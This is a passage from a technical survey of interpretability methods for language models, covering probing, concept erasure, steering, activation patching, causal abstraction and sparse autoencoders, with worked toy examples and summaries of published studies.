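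They also built an artificial task in which a model decides whether two strings begin with the same letter, "a" or "b". They inserted the letter "c" into half the strings at random. Although "c" was noise, a probe could detect it well above chance. Models with smaller activations encoded less of it and did the main task equally well, which suggests that models encode irrelevant information partly because they have spare capacity.

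Some variation in tense probably remained despite the control, because the automatic tense labels agreed with those of an established benchmark only 89 percent of the time. Training only on the past tense also would not push a model to discard information about tense. The experiment therefore shows that a concept can be decodable without having been useful in training, but it does not show whether a model trained on ordinary data uses tense.

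### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure is one way to test whether a model uses a concept that probes can decode. A researcher alters the activations so that a class of probes can no longer recover the concept, then runs the rest of the model on the altered activations. If the output gets worse, the model may have used the concept.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses probes to decide what to remove. A linear probe for a yes-or-no concept has a vector of weights $w$, which is a direction in the space of activations. INLP removes each activation's component along that direction:

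$$\tilde{a} = a - \frac{a \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

The dot product $a \cdot w$ measures how far the activation extends along $w$, and the formula subtracts that much, so the probe now gets zero from every activation. Another probe might still find the concept along a different direction, so the researcher trains a new one on the altered activations, removes its direction too, and repeats until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. If the concept has several labels, each round removes one direction per label.

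*LEACE* (2023) replaced the repeated training with a formula. Its starting point is that a linear predictor can get nothing from the activations if they have zero covariance with the concept's labels $Z$, meaning that no number in the activation tends to rise or fall with the label. Of all the linear transformations (with a constant shift allowed) that achieve this, the method picks the one that changes the activations least:

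$$\min_r \; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert r(a) - a \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Cov}(r(a), Z) = 0$$

The solution, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) writes it, is

$$r(a) = a - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{+1/2} (a - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Reading from the right, the formula subtracts the mean, then rescales the activations so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated ($\Sigma^{+1/2}$). The matrix $P$ picks out the part of the rescaled activation that covaries with the concept, and $\Sigma^{1/2}$ undoes the rescaling. The result is subtracted from the original activation. For a yes-or-no concept, this removes a single direction, whereas INLP may need many rounds.

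The guarantees of both methods apply only to linear predictors. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out, a small neural network may still recover the concept after LEACE, and the later layers of a language model are nonlinear too.

### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used INLP to test which grammatical information BERT needs to predict words. The researchers took the activations from BERT's last layer, erased one concept at a time, and passed the result to the part of BERT that predicts a word. In the first experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, and BERT was right about 94 percent of the time before any erasure.

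Removing directions from a model's representations can hurt its performance, whatever information those directions carry. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions and counted a concept as important only if erasing it did more damage than this random removal.

| Concept erased | Probe accuracy before erasure (%) | Directions removed | Words correct after erasure (%) | Words correct after random removal (%) |
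|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The clearest case is part of speech with 12 tags, where erasure lowered accuracy by 32 points and random removal lowered it by fewer than 5. Phrase boundaries were also easy to decode, but erasing them did not reduce accuracy. The result for grammatical relations means little, because erasing them removed 738 directions from a BERT activation that has only 768 dimensions, and removing any 738 would leave very little information.

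Elazar and colleagues report that probe accuracy did not correlate with importance (a rank correlation of 0.085), but they tested only six concepts, which is far too few to settle that. The kind of error BERT made is better evidence. When they hid the words and erased part-of-speech information, accuracy fell from 82 to 17 percent on determiners such as "the", but only from 43 to 34 percent on nouns. In one sentence BERT replaced "of" with "say". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb for 200 before the erasure and 3,982 after it. This is what one would expect if BERT had lost information about parts of speech.

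If erasing a concept leaves a model's performance unchanged, the model may still use that concept. Erasing phrase boundaries did not lower BERT's accuracy when the word it had to predict was visible, but lowered it by about a point when the word was hidden, slightly more than random removal did. BERT may also have finished using this information before the last layer, and erasing it from some middle layers did lower accuracy. If a concept is erased from an early layer, later layers can rebuild it. When Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from any of the first seven layers, with the words visible, the accuracy of probes on later layers fell by only 6 to 13 points. Barez and colleagues add that redundant copies of the erased information may preserve a behavior.

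### Slanted probes

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that when erasure lowers performance, the probe may have led INLP to remove the wrong information. A probe trained to find a concept can give weight to other features correlated with it, even when those features don't improve its accuracy.

In the toy review model, the wording and the recommendation agree in 90 percent of reviews, and the activation $(a_1, a_2)$ is $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, -1)$. In the other 10 percent, the reviewer criticises the film but strongly recommends it, $(-1, 3)$, or praises it but strongly advises against it, $(1, -3)$. A probe for recommendations that uses only $a_2$ makes no errors, and every activation lies at least 1 unit from its decision boundary. A probe that uses the sum $a_1 + a_2$ also makes no errors, and every activation lies about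 1.41 units from its boundary. Many training methods favour the probe with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest activation, so they pick the second probe.

INLP then removes the direction $(1, 1)$, and the activations $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ both become $(0, 0)$. The output is now zero for 90 percent of reviews, so the model can no longer classify them. Someone using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that the model relied on recommendations.

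Neither of Elazar and colleagues' controls would catch this error. The first removes a random direction, which in the toy model leaves nearly three quarters of the verdicts correct on average, so the erasure looks specifically harmful. The second gives the erased labels back to the model and retrains its final step. They take a recovery in performance as evidence that losing the labels can account for the damage. Performance recovered fully for part of speech with 12 tags, but it would also recover in the toy model, because the retrained step could work out the verdict from the recommendation.

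Kumar and colleagues prove the general result under conditions that ought to favour the probe. Separate numbers in the activation encode the concept and the main task, and the concept's numbers are enough to predict it perfectly. If the task's numbers also separate the examples closest to the boundary, a maximum-margin probe will use them. The first projection then mixes the two kinds of information or damages only the task information. With enough further rounds, INLP can destroy all the information in the activation.

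They also tested erasure on three collections of real text and one synthetic task. The more strongly the concept correlated with the main task, the more task information INLP removed, until the model did no better than chance. When they started with a classifier that did not use the concept, INLP either made it use the concept or lowered its accuracy. Adversarial removal, which trains the model against a probe that predicts the concept, often left about as much of the concept in place as ordinary training did.

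Elazar and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They note that their classifiers can rely on any feature that correlates with the label, and they urge caution about causal interpretations. But Kumar and colleagues' result is stronger, because it applies even when the correlated feature doesn't improve the probe.

One possible reply is to use a better eraser, such as LEACE. In the toy model, this means subtracting $(0.8, 1.2)$, the average activation for reviews that recommend the film, from the activation of each of those reviews and adding it to the activations of the others. The activation $(1, 1)$ becomes $(0.2, -0.2)$, and $(-1, 3)$ becomes $(-1.8, 1.8)$. Every verdict is still correct, but the output for a typical favourable review drops from 2 to 0.4. LEACE therefore does less damage than INLP, but it still weakens information about wording because wording and recommendation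 are correlated in these reviews.

*Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) constructs an extreme case in which LEACE has to set the whole representation to zero, although the covariance between the features and the concept being erased is small. A newer method, SPLINCE, also requires the activations to keep their covariance with the main task's labels. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) shows that LEACE's constraint and SPLINCE's additional one can be stated in the same framework. SPLINCE protects the task the researcher names, but not other information that the model might use.

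The choice of data may matter more than the formula. If wording and recommendation were uncorrelated in the reviews used to fit the eraser, LEACE would alter only $a_2$ and the toy model's output would not change. To build such a dataset, the researcher has to know which other concepts to balance and find enough texts in which they vary independently.

### Steering along the probe's direction

Instead of erasing a concept, a researcher can push the activation towards one of its values. The simplest way is to add the probe's direction:

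$$\tilde{a} = a + \alpha \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size and sign of the push. This is called steering. Barez and colleagues trace its use with probes to Giulianelli and colleagues, who in 2018 used a trained probe for subject-verb agreement to alter a language model's activations and improved its predictions. Steering directions can also come from the difference between two average activations, as in Walsh and Barkett's experiment on gambling. The two kinds of intervention are closely related. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that removing a steering direction is a special case of LEACE, for activations with zero mean and uncorrelated directions of equal variance.

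*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, a 2021 paper on subject-verb agreement, uses a method called AlterRep, which is meant to change the encoded value rather than just remove it. AlterRep pushes an activation across the boundary of a linear probe, so that the probe outputs the opposite value, and leaves unchanged the part of the activation that the probe does not use. If the model's choice of verb changes in the predicted direction, that is more informative than a general loss of accuracy.

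But steering along a probe's direction can change more than the concept the probe detects. In the toy model, adding the direction $(1, 1)$ raises the output because it raises $a_1$ along with $a_2$. The researcher would see a steady, predictable effect from a probe that detects recommendations perfectly, even though the model ignores recommendations. A strong push can also produce activations that never occur in normal use. Successful steering therefore shows that this edit affects the output, but showing that the model normally uses the concept takes more evidence.

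In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) combined probing with steering to study political ideology. They asked three models from 2023, each with about seven billion parameters, to write from the perspective of different members of the US Congress. They trained linear probes on the activations of the models' attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens. The probes predicted each politician's DW-NOMINATE score, a measure of ideology based on voting records. The heads whose activations best predicted the score were mostly in the middle layers.

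The same probes predicted the political slant of news outlets when the models wrote in the style of those outlets, so the probes are unlikely to have learned only to recognise particular politicians. When the researchers pushed the activations of these heads along the probes' directions, the models' text became more liberal or more conservative.

This is better evidence than either the probes or the steering would give alone, because a direction found in text about politicians carried over to news outlets and also changed what the models wrote. But the direction might represent party membership or a partisan way of speaking rather than ideology, since voting records in Congress follow party closely. The steering also doesn't show that the models rely on these heads when nobody edits them. These limits may not matter to a political scientist who wants to adjust the slant of generated text,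 but they matter a great deal for the claim that the model judges politicians by their ideology.

### Readable early, hard to steer

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) measured decoding and steering side by side as models learned. Xun used six sizes of Pythia, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia is a family of models released in 2023 with saved copies, or checkpoints, from many points in training. Xun tested eight checkpoints of each size, from step 1,000 to step 143,000, on four kinds of task in which the model had to pick a particular answer token.

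Linear probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.990 at every model size, from the first checkpoint (1,000 steps) onwards. A model has learned little by then, so these scores may reflect how easily a probe can identify the input more than anything the model had computed. Voita and Titov's probes similarly did well on a partly random network.

To test steering, Xun added the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, at a single place in the network and measured the change in the answer's lead over its strongest rival. The comparison was with random directions of the same length at the same place:

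$$z = \frac{e - \mu_{\text{random}}}{\sigma_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $e$ is the average effect of the probe's direction, and $\mu_{\text{random}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{random}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the effects of random directions. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, $z$ lay between −2 and 2, so the probe's direction did no more than a random one. Four of the other five effects were negative, all within the first 2,000 steps, so steering towards the right answer made it less likely. The only positive one occurred in the largest model at step 8,000 and had disappeared by step 16,000. About two of the 48 values of $z$ would fall outside the range from −2 to 2 by chance.

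Xun concludes that researchers should not infer from a probe's accuracy that they can steer a model with it, and the data support that for these tasks. But the data do not show that the models ignored the information. Over training, the AUROC of the 2.8-billion-parameter model's own answer scores rose from 0.534 to 0.968. By the end, the model distinguished right answers from wrong ones very well, so the relevant information must have reached the output, even though steering along the probe's direction still had no detectable effect.

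Both can be true in the toy model if we add a third number to the activation, $a_3$, which is always ten times $a_1$ but has no effect on the output. A maximum-margin probe for praise will rely mostly on $a_3$, because that is where the two groups of reviews are furthest apart. A push of length 1 along the probe's direction raises $a_1$ by only about 0.1 and the output by about 0.2, whereas the same push along $a_1$ would raise the output by 2. So even though the model relies entirely on praise, pushing along the direction that best detects praise is a poor way to change it.

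The edit might also miss copies of the information elsewhere. Xun changed the activations at one place, but a transformer can bring in the same information from other tokens or combine it in a way that adding a single vector does not reproduce. The measurement was also not very sensitive in the larger models. No effect of a length-1 push along a probe's direction exceeded 0.016 in the study, while random pushes typically moved the score by 0.029 in the 6.9-billion-parameter model and 0.033 in the largest. Xun reports that stronger edits did no better in the cells with null results, which counts against the simplest version of this worry, that the edits were too weak.

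Xun describes the edit as deliberately weak and transparent, a test of whether a direction that can be used to decode information from a model can also be used to change what the model does. Trained interventions at several places in the model might succeed where this edit failed. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its models are small and old by 2026 standards. A repeat on two sizes of another model family, OLMo-2, gave results in the same direction, but weaker. Xun fixed the analysis in advance, including the two main hypotheses about how the onset of control changes with model size and with training, and reports that the tests of both were indeterminate.

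### Interventions without a probe

If a probe's direction is unreliable, one option is to take the direction from the model itself. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, do this with a method called HDMI. Given "The key ___ on the table", a model should prefer "is" to "are". HDMI computes which change to the activation would most increase the score of "are" relative to "is", and makes a series of small steps in that direction. At the last layer, this is simply the difference between the output weights for the two words:

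$$\tilde{a} = a + \alpha\,(u_{\text{are}} - u_{\text{is}})$$

where $u$ is the row of output weights for a word and $\alpha$ is the step size. The researcher needs no labelled activations to find the direction, but has to know which words express the concept.

The paper scores interventions on completeness and selectivity. Completeness is how fully the target concept, such as the grammatical number of the subject, takes its new value. Selectivity here means how little another concept changes, such as the number of a different noun nearby. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, which is high only if both are. On Wikipedia sentences that test subject-verb agreement, HDMI had a reliability of 0.87 with Llama 3 8B, a model from 2024, compared with 0.77 for AlterRep and less than 0.5 for two methods that follow a probe's gradient. On one test of longer-range grammatical links, however, HDMI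 scored 0.63 with Llama, while one of the gradient methods scored 0.96.

Khorasani and colleagues still use probes for scoring. They train separate probes for the target concept and the other concept, on data chosen so that the two are nearly independent, and never train them on edited activations. Choosing the data this way addresses the correlation that Kumar and colleagues warned about, but only for the two concepts being measured.

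HDMI's effect on the verb also doesn't give the evidence of use that amnesic probing was designed to provide, because an edit chosen to make "are" more likely will do so whether or not the model normally uses the subject's number. A change in the separate probe's output is more informative, because the edit wasn't optimised for that probe. But the experiments mostly edit the last layer, where the verb is already largely determined, and a probe for the subject's number could succeed there by detecting the verb the model is about to produce.

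## Tracing causes inside the network

Erasure and steering can leave a network with activations that no text would produce. Activation patching reduces this problem by replacing activations with ones from another run of the same model. Researchers use it to find which parts of a network carry the information that determines an answer.

### Patching one pair of sentences

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain the method with two landmarks. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Suppose a researcher wants to test the activation that layer 10 computes for the word "in":

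1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower sentence and store that activation.
2. Run it on the Colosseum sentence and record the scores of "Paris" and "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum sentence again, overwrite the activation with the stored one, and let the later layers compute as usual.

If the answer changes to "Paris", the activation carries something about the landmark that affects the answer. Often the scores move without changing the answer, so researchers measure how much of the difference between the two runs the patch restores. Let $m$ be the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome":

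$$\text{share restored} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{Colosseum}}}{m_{\text{Eiffel}} - m_{\text{Colosseum}}}$$

As a hypothetical example, if $m$ is 4 for the Eiffel Tower, −5 for the Colosseum and 1.3 after the patch, the share is (1.3 + 5) / (4 + 5) = 0.7, so the patch restored 70 percent of the difference.

If the two sentences have the same number of tokens, replacing a layer's activations for every token always restores the original output completely, because the later layers receive nothing else. Researchers therefore patch something smaller, such as one token's activation or the output of a single attention head or MLP block (a small network inside each layer that processes each token separately).

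A patch tests only what differs between the two texts. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic methods, that the choice of the second text largely defines the task. One of their tasks is indirect object identification, where a model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". If the second text replaces one of these names with a random name, the patch tests how the model prefers the right name to a random one, rather than how it chooses between Mary and John.

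A patch can also miss a component that matters. Makelov and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers disabled one component and others that are normally inactive took over.

### Direct and indirect effects

Patching one component measures an indirect effect. The term comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of causal inference, and means the part of a cause's effect that passes through a given intermediate step, the mediator. For example, a model might have to continue "The nurse said that" with "she" or "he". The researcher changes "nurse" to "man" and measures how much of the effect on the model's choice passes through one attention head.

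Let $x$ be the original text and $x'$ the changed one, and let $M(x)$ be the head's normal output for $x$. Write $y(x, m)$ for the lead of "she" over "he" when the model reads $x$ and the researcher sets the head's output to $m$. Then

$$\text{total effect} = y(x', M(x')) - y(x, M(x))$$

$$\text{direct effect} = y(x', M(x)) - y(x, M(x))$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = y(x, M(x')) - y(x, M(x))$$

To measure the indirect effect, researchers keep the text the same and give the head the output it would have had for the other text, which is a patch. To measure the direct effect, they change the text and keep the head's old output. "Direct" here means only "not through this head", since the effect may still pass through hundreds of other components.

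The two parts need not add up to the total. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the lead of "she" is 2 for the nurse and −3 for the man, a total effect of −5. Patching the head in the nurse sentence lowers the lead to 0.5, an indirect effect of −1.5. Changing the text but keeping the head's old output gives −1, a direct effect of −3. The sum is −4.5. The exact decomposition is

$$\text{total effect} = \text{direct effect} + \big[\,y(x', M(x')) - y(x', M(x))\,\big]$$

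where the bracket is the head's effect in the man sentence, here −2. The head therefore accounts for 30 percent of the total when measured in one sentence and 40 percent when measured in the other, so a statement that a component "mediates 30 percent of the bias" needs to specify the text in which someone measured it.

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig and colleagues applied this analysis to large pretrained language models, treating individual neurons and attention heads as mediators of gender bias. They found that some components worked relatively independently of one another and captured complementary aspects of the bias. They also argue that the method can reveal causal patterns common to transformers, not only the peculiarities of one model.

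### Where a model plans a rhyme

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used patching to check what probes had suggested. They had models complete rhyming couplets. After "She felt a sudden sense of fright," a model might write "and hoped that dawn would end the night." They wanted to know whether the model already has a rhyme prepared at the line break, before it writes the second line. They tested 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

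Each model wrote second lines for 1,200 couplets, and linear probes learned to predict the rhyming word from the activation at the newline token, on average eight tokens before the word appeared. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The newline probes did far better than that, and also better than probes on the tokens that followed. In Gemma-3, the newline's lead in accuracy over the next token grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion one. In the other two families, only the largest model showed a clear lead.

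This looks as if larger models plan their rhymes at the line break. Ma and Rui point out that the newline's activation might instead pick up information from the rhyme word without any later computation reading it there. To test this, they took couplets whose first lines differed in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and patched activations from one into the other. They then counted how many completions rhymed with the new word. Patching every layer at once gave these results for the largest model in each family:

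| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word (%) | New rhyme after patching the newline (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |

In the other 11 models, patching the newline produced the new rhyme at most 7 percent of the time. Ma and Rui also patched in activations from an unrelated sentence, or all zeros, at the last word, and this had almost no effect.

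Ma and Rui also patched Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time. Patching the last word worked in the early layers, but its effect fell sharply around layer 30, as the effect of patching the newline rose to a peak of 63 percent in layer 33. They traced this shift to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Patching any one of these heads at the newline had no effect, but when they sent only the last word's changed information through all five, 57 percent of completions used the new rhyme.

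Ma and Rui leave open whether Gemma normally uses rhyme information at the newline or does so only when somebody inserts it there. The timing suggests that it normally does. Replacing the last word's activation has little effect after layer 30, so the rhyme must reach the output by another route, and the newline is the obvious candidate.

The negative results are harder to interpret because, when a researcher patches only the newline, the original rhyme word is still in the text and the model can still use it. In these tests, Qwen3 and Llama-3 followed the last word when it conflicted with the newline, but the newline may still play some role when the two agree. The patching results also come from a single task and only five pairs of couplets, with 20 completions each. Ma and Rui cite earlier evidence of a similar move to the newline in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024.

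### Testing a hypothesised algorithm

Patching can locate information without identifying it. An activation that changes the output from "Rome" to "Paris" might carry the city, the country or the identity of the tower. Causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues developed for neural networks, tests a more specific hypothesis. The researcher writes a simple algorithm with named variables and specifies which activations should carry each one. If the hypothesis is right, swapping the activations for a variable changes the network's output in the same way that swapping the variable itself changes the algorithm's output.

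Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with addition. A schoolbook algorithm adds the ones digits and sets a carry variable to 1 if their sum is 10 or more. The carry is 1 for 17 + 25, which equals 42, and 0 for 30 + 47. An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on 17 + 25 but takes the carry from 30 + 47, which gives 32. The researcher then runs the language model on 17 + 25, replaces the activations said to hold the carry with those from 30 + 47, and checks whether the model also answers 32. Because 32 is wrong for both sums, a patch that only copied over the answer to 30 + 47 would fail this test.

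The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\, N_{b \leftarrow s} = A_{b \leftarrow s} \,\big]$$

Here $D$ is a set of pairs, each with a base input $b$ and a source input $s$. $N_{b \leftarrow s}$ is the network's output on $b$ after the swap from $s$, and $A_{b \leftarrow s}$ is the algorithm's. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't.

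The score depends on which pairs of sums are tested. If two sums have the same carry, the swap should change nothing, so even activations that have no effect on the output would pass. Two randomly chosen sums have the same carry about half the time. A fair test therefore needs enough pairs in which the swap should change the answer.

### Learning which directions to swap

A variable may be spread over many numbers in an activation, each of which also helps to encode other things. Swapping whole numbers would then change too much or too little. Distributed alignment search (DAS), another method by Geiger and colleagues, looks for directions to swap instead. With one direction $v$ of length 1, the swap is

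$$\tilde{a}_b = a_b + (v \cdot a_s - v \cdot a_b)\, v$$

where $a_b$ and $a_s$ are the activations for the base and the source. The formula gives the base activation the source's value along $v$ and leaves everything at right angles to $v$ unchanged.

DAS starts from random directions. It makes the swap for many pairs, compares the network's output with the algorithm's, and adjusts the directions by gradient descent until the two agree as often as possible. The network's weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures accuracy on pairs not used in training.

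Unlike a probe, which learns from labels for the concept, DAS learns from how the swap affects the output. It can therefore avoid directions that detect a concept perfectly but have no effect, such as the recommendation number in the toy review model. But its training rewards any direction that produces the right output, so DAS may find one that the unedited network never uses.

### A swap that works for the wrong reason

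Makelov and colleagues show how this can happen in a network with one input $x$, a hidden layer of three numbers and one output:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The output doesn't depend on $h_1$. It would change with $h_2$, but $h_2$ is always zero, so only $h_3$ carries the input to the output. If the base input is 1, the source input is 5, and we swap along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which doesn't involve $h_3$, the hidden layer changes from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is then $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. For every pair of inputs, the swap produces the same output as the source input would.

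The direction combines a number that tracks the input but does not affect the output with one that can affect the output but never varies. The swap writes part of the first number's variation into the second, which activates a pathway the network does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

Makelov and colleagues found an example in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model. Wang and colleagues had already traced how it completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal to copy the other name. The MLP block in layer 8 seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used DAS to look for the position signal both there and in the layer's overall output, which sums the outputs of all components up to that point.

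| What they patched in layer 8 | Lead of the correct name lost (%) | Answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8 | 0.0 |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Same direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole layer output | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| DAS direction in the layer output | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Same direction, without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

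Patching the whole MLP activation slightly increased the correct name's lead, but patching one direction within it removed almost half of that lead. The MLP's hidden activation has 3,072 numbers, which a fixed matrix reduces to 768 before the rest of the network receives them, so at least 2,304 dimensions cannot affect the output. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, most of the effect disappeared. The direction in the layer's overall output passed the corresponding test, and they consider it a faithful representation of name position.

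Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that real representations will often extend into dimensions that later computations ignore, because nothing in training prevents it. They apply the removal test to $h_3$, which actually carries the signal in the toy network. Its direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, splits into a part that has no effect on the output, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and one that does, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. When the swap uses only the second part, the output moves from 1 to only 1.8, so $h_3$ fails the test.

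That calculation leaves the second part at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1 first, as the swap formula requires, gives an output of 5, so $h_3$ passes the test. But the misleading direction then passes too, because the toy network's output depends on a single direction and both remainders point along it. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test does not work in this network, but not for the reason they give. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in the toy case, since rotating the hidden layer would exchange the roles of the two directions. They reply that in a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix activations from separate components.

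The two groups also disagree about GPT-2. Wu and colleagues consider flipping 4.2 percent of answers a failure to find anything, because they saw an interchange accuracy of about 85 percent in a study of another model, Alpaca. Makelov and colleagues think the change in the lead matters more, because several components often share a signal and three such components together would change the answer.

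In the reply's favour, the MLP direction would not have misled a researcher who insisted on high interchange accuracy. But the toy network shows that a direction can reach perfect accuracy even if it carries nothing in normal use. The evidence that exposed the problem in GPT-2 came from outside the swap, from Wang and colleagues' earlier analysis and the weak effect of patching the whole MLP.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

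DAS in effect rotates an activation, swaps some of the resulting coordinates and rotates back. The definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map in place of the rotation, including a neural network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if there is no limit on how complicated the map can be, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task.

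The proof resembles Pimentel and colleagues' argument that activations hold as much information as the text. If every input has its own activation, the map can identify the input, compute the algorithm's variables, and store each value in a separate place. After the researcher swaps the values, the reverse map only has to return an activation that makes the rest of the network produce the output the algorithm predicts. Because the map itself computes the algorithm, we learn nothing about the network from the good fit.

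The theorem has five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. No layer may lose information about the input, and every layer must have some activation that leads to each possible output. The right layers must contain enough numbers to hold every variable, and the network must solve the task. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that in some settings a layer can lose information or have no activation that leads to a given output, but they consider all five assumptions reasonable for language models.

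Their experiments go further than the theorem, because high scores appeared even in networks that couldn't do the task. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification. The algorithm's one variable recorded the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, interchange accuracy was perfect for randomly initialised models of every size. After training, the two smallest models still couldn't identify the right name, yet their interchange accuracy was well above their task accuracy.

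Accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names absent from the map's training data, so the maps had not found something general. In a small network that compared pairs of vectors, accuracy for one of three proposed algorithms never rose much above 50 percent, even with the nonlinear map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a practical limit, the map's capacity.

Restricting the maps makes the claim informative again, because a network can then fail the test. With linear maps, accuracy on the 410-million-parameter Pythia rose roughly in step with the model's own ability and was nearly perfect only at the end of training. This seems to support the assumption that the model encodes name order linearly. But Sutter and colleagues admit they cannot formally justify this intuition, and the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

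Rozner and Shain (2026) argue in *Perturbation* that the linear restriction is too loose, since earlier studies found that linear DAS produced substantial effects in untrained models, and also too strict, since other studies found concepts encoded nonlinearly. One of the studies they cite added control tasks similar to Hewitt and Liang's. After this correction, DAS was less selective on average than methods that do not train on the effect they measure, including taking the difference between two average activations.

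A successful swap is much better evidence if the researcher limits the class of maps in advance, gets a clearly lower score on an untrained copy of the network, and tests the map on words it was not fitted to. Restricting the maps to linear ones also needs some independent support. Each requirement rules out a known way of getting a high score when the model doesn't use the variable, but together they don't prove that the model uses it when nobody intervenes.

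Rozner and Shain propose avoiding maps by fine-tuning a model on a single altered example and checking which other examples change with it. In one test they removed the ending "-er" from words such as "teacher" and "taller". In the trained model RoBERTa-large, the change spread mainly to words with the same kind of "-er". The spread separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.889, compared with 0.518, close to chance, in an untrained copy. This method needs no assumption about the geometry of activations. However, it measures how a change to the weights generalises, not what the model computes for a given sentence, and it does not show where in the network the distinction lies.

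### Features without labels

DAS needs a hypothesis before it can start. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) propose candidate features from the activations alone. An SAE is a small network that expands each activation into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activation from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat{a} = W_d f + b_d$$

$$\min \; \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$$

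ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The first term of the objective rewards accurate reconstruction and the second penalises active features, so a larger $\lambda$ makes the SAE use fewer features. Each feature $f_j$ has its own direction, a column of $W_d$. As with clusters, researchers name the features afterwards by reading the texts that activate each one most.

According to Barez and colleagues, by mid-2024 SAEs could extract features from models with billions of parameters. They also list recurring faults. Some features never become active, and others are duplicates. A broad concept may split into several narrow features, or a narrow feature may take over some of the cases that a broad one should cover. Training a second SAE from a different random start can produce different features. So an SAE feature is only a hypothesis about what the model represents.

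### Comparing the methods

Until recently, researchers usually tested each new method on tasks and measures they chose themselves. Mueller and colleagues introduced a benchmark that compares methods on shared tasks, using GPT-2 Small and three models from 2024 (Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B). The benchmark has two parts, and researchers can submit new methods to its public leaderboards.

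One part concerns circuits, which are sets of components and connections that together perform a task. A good circuit reproduces the model's behaviour even when the researcher patches everything outside it. Mueller and colleagues measure this with a ratio similar to the share restored, where 1 means the circuit alone gives the same difference in scores as the full model. They compute the ratio for circuits of many sizes and report its average distance from 1, so lower is better.

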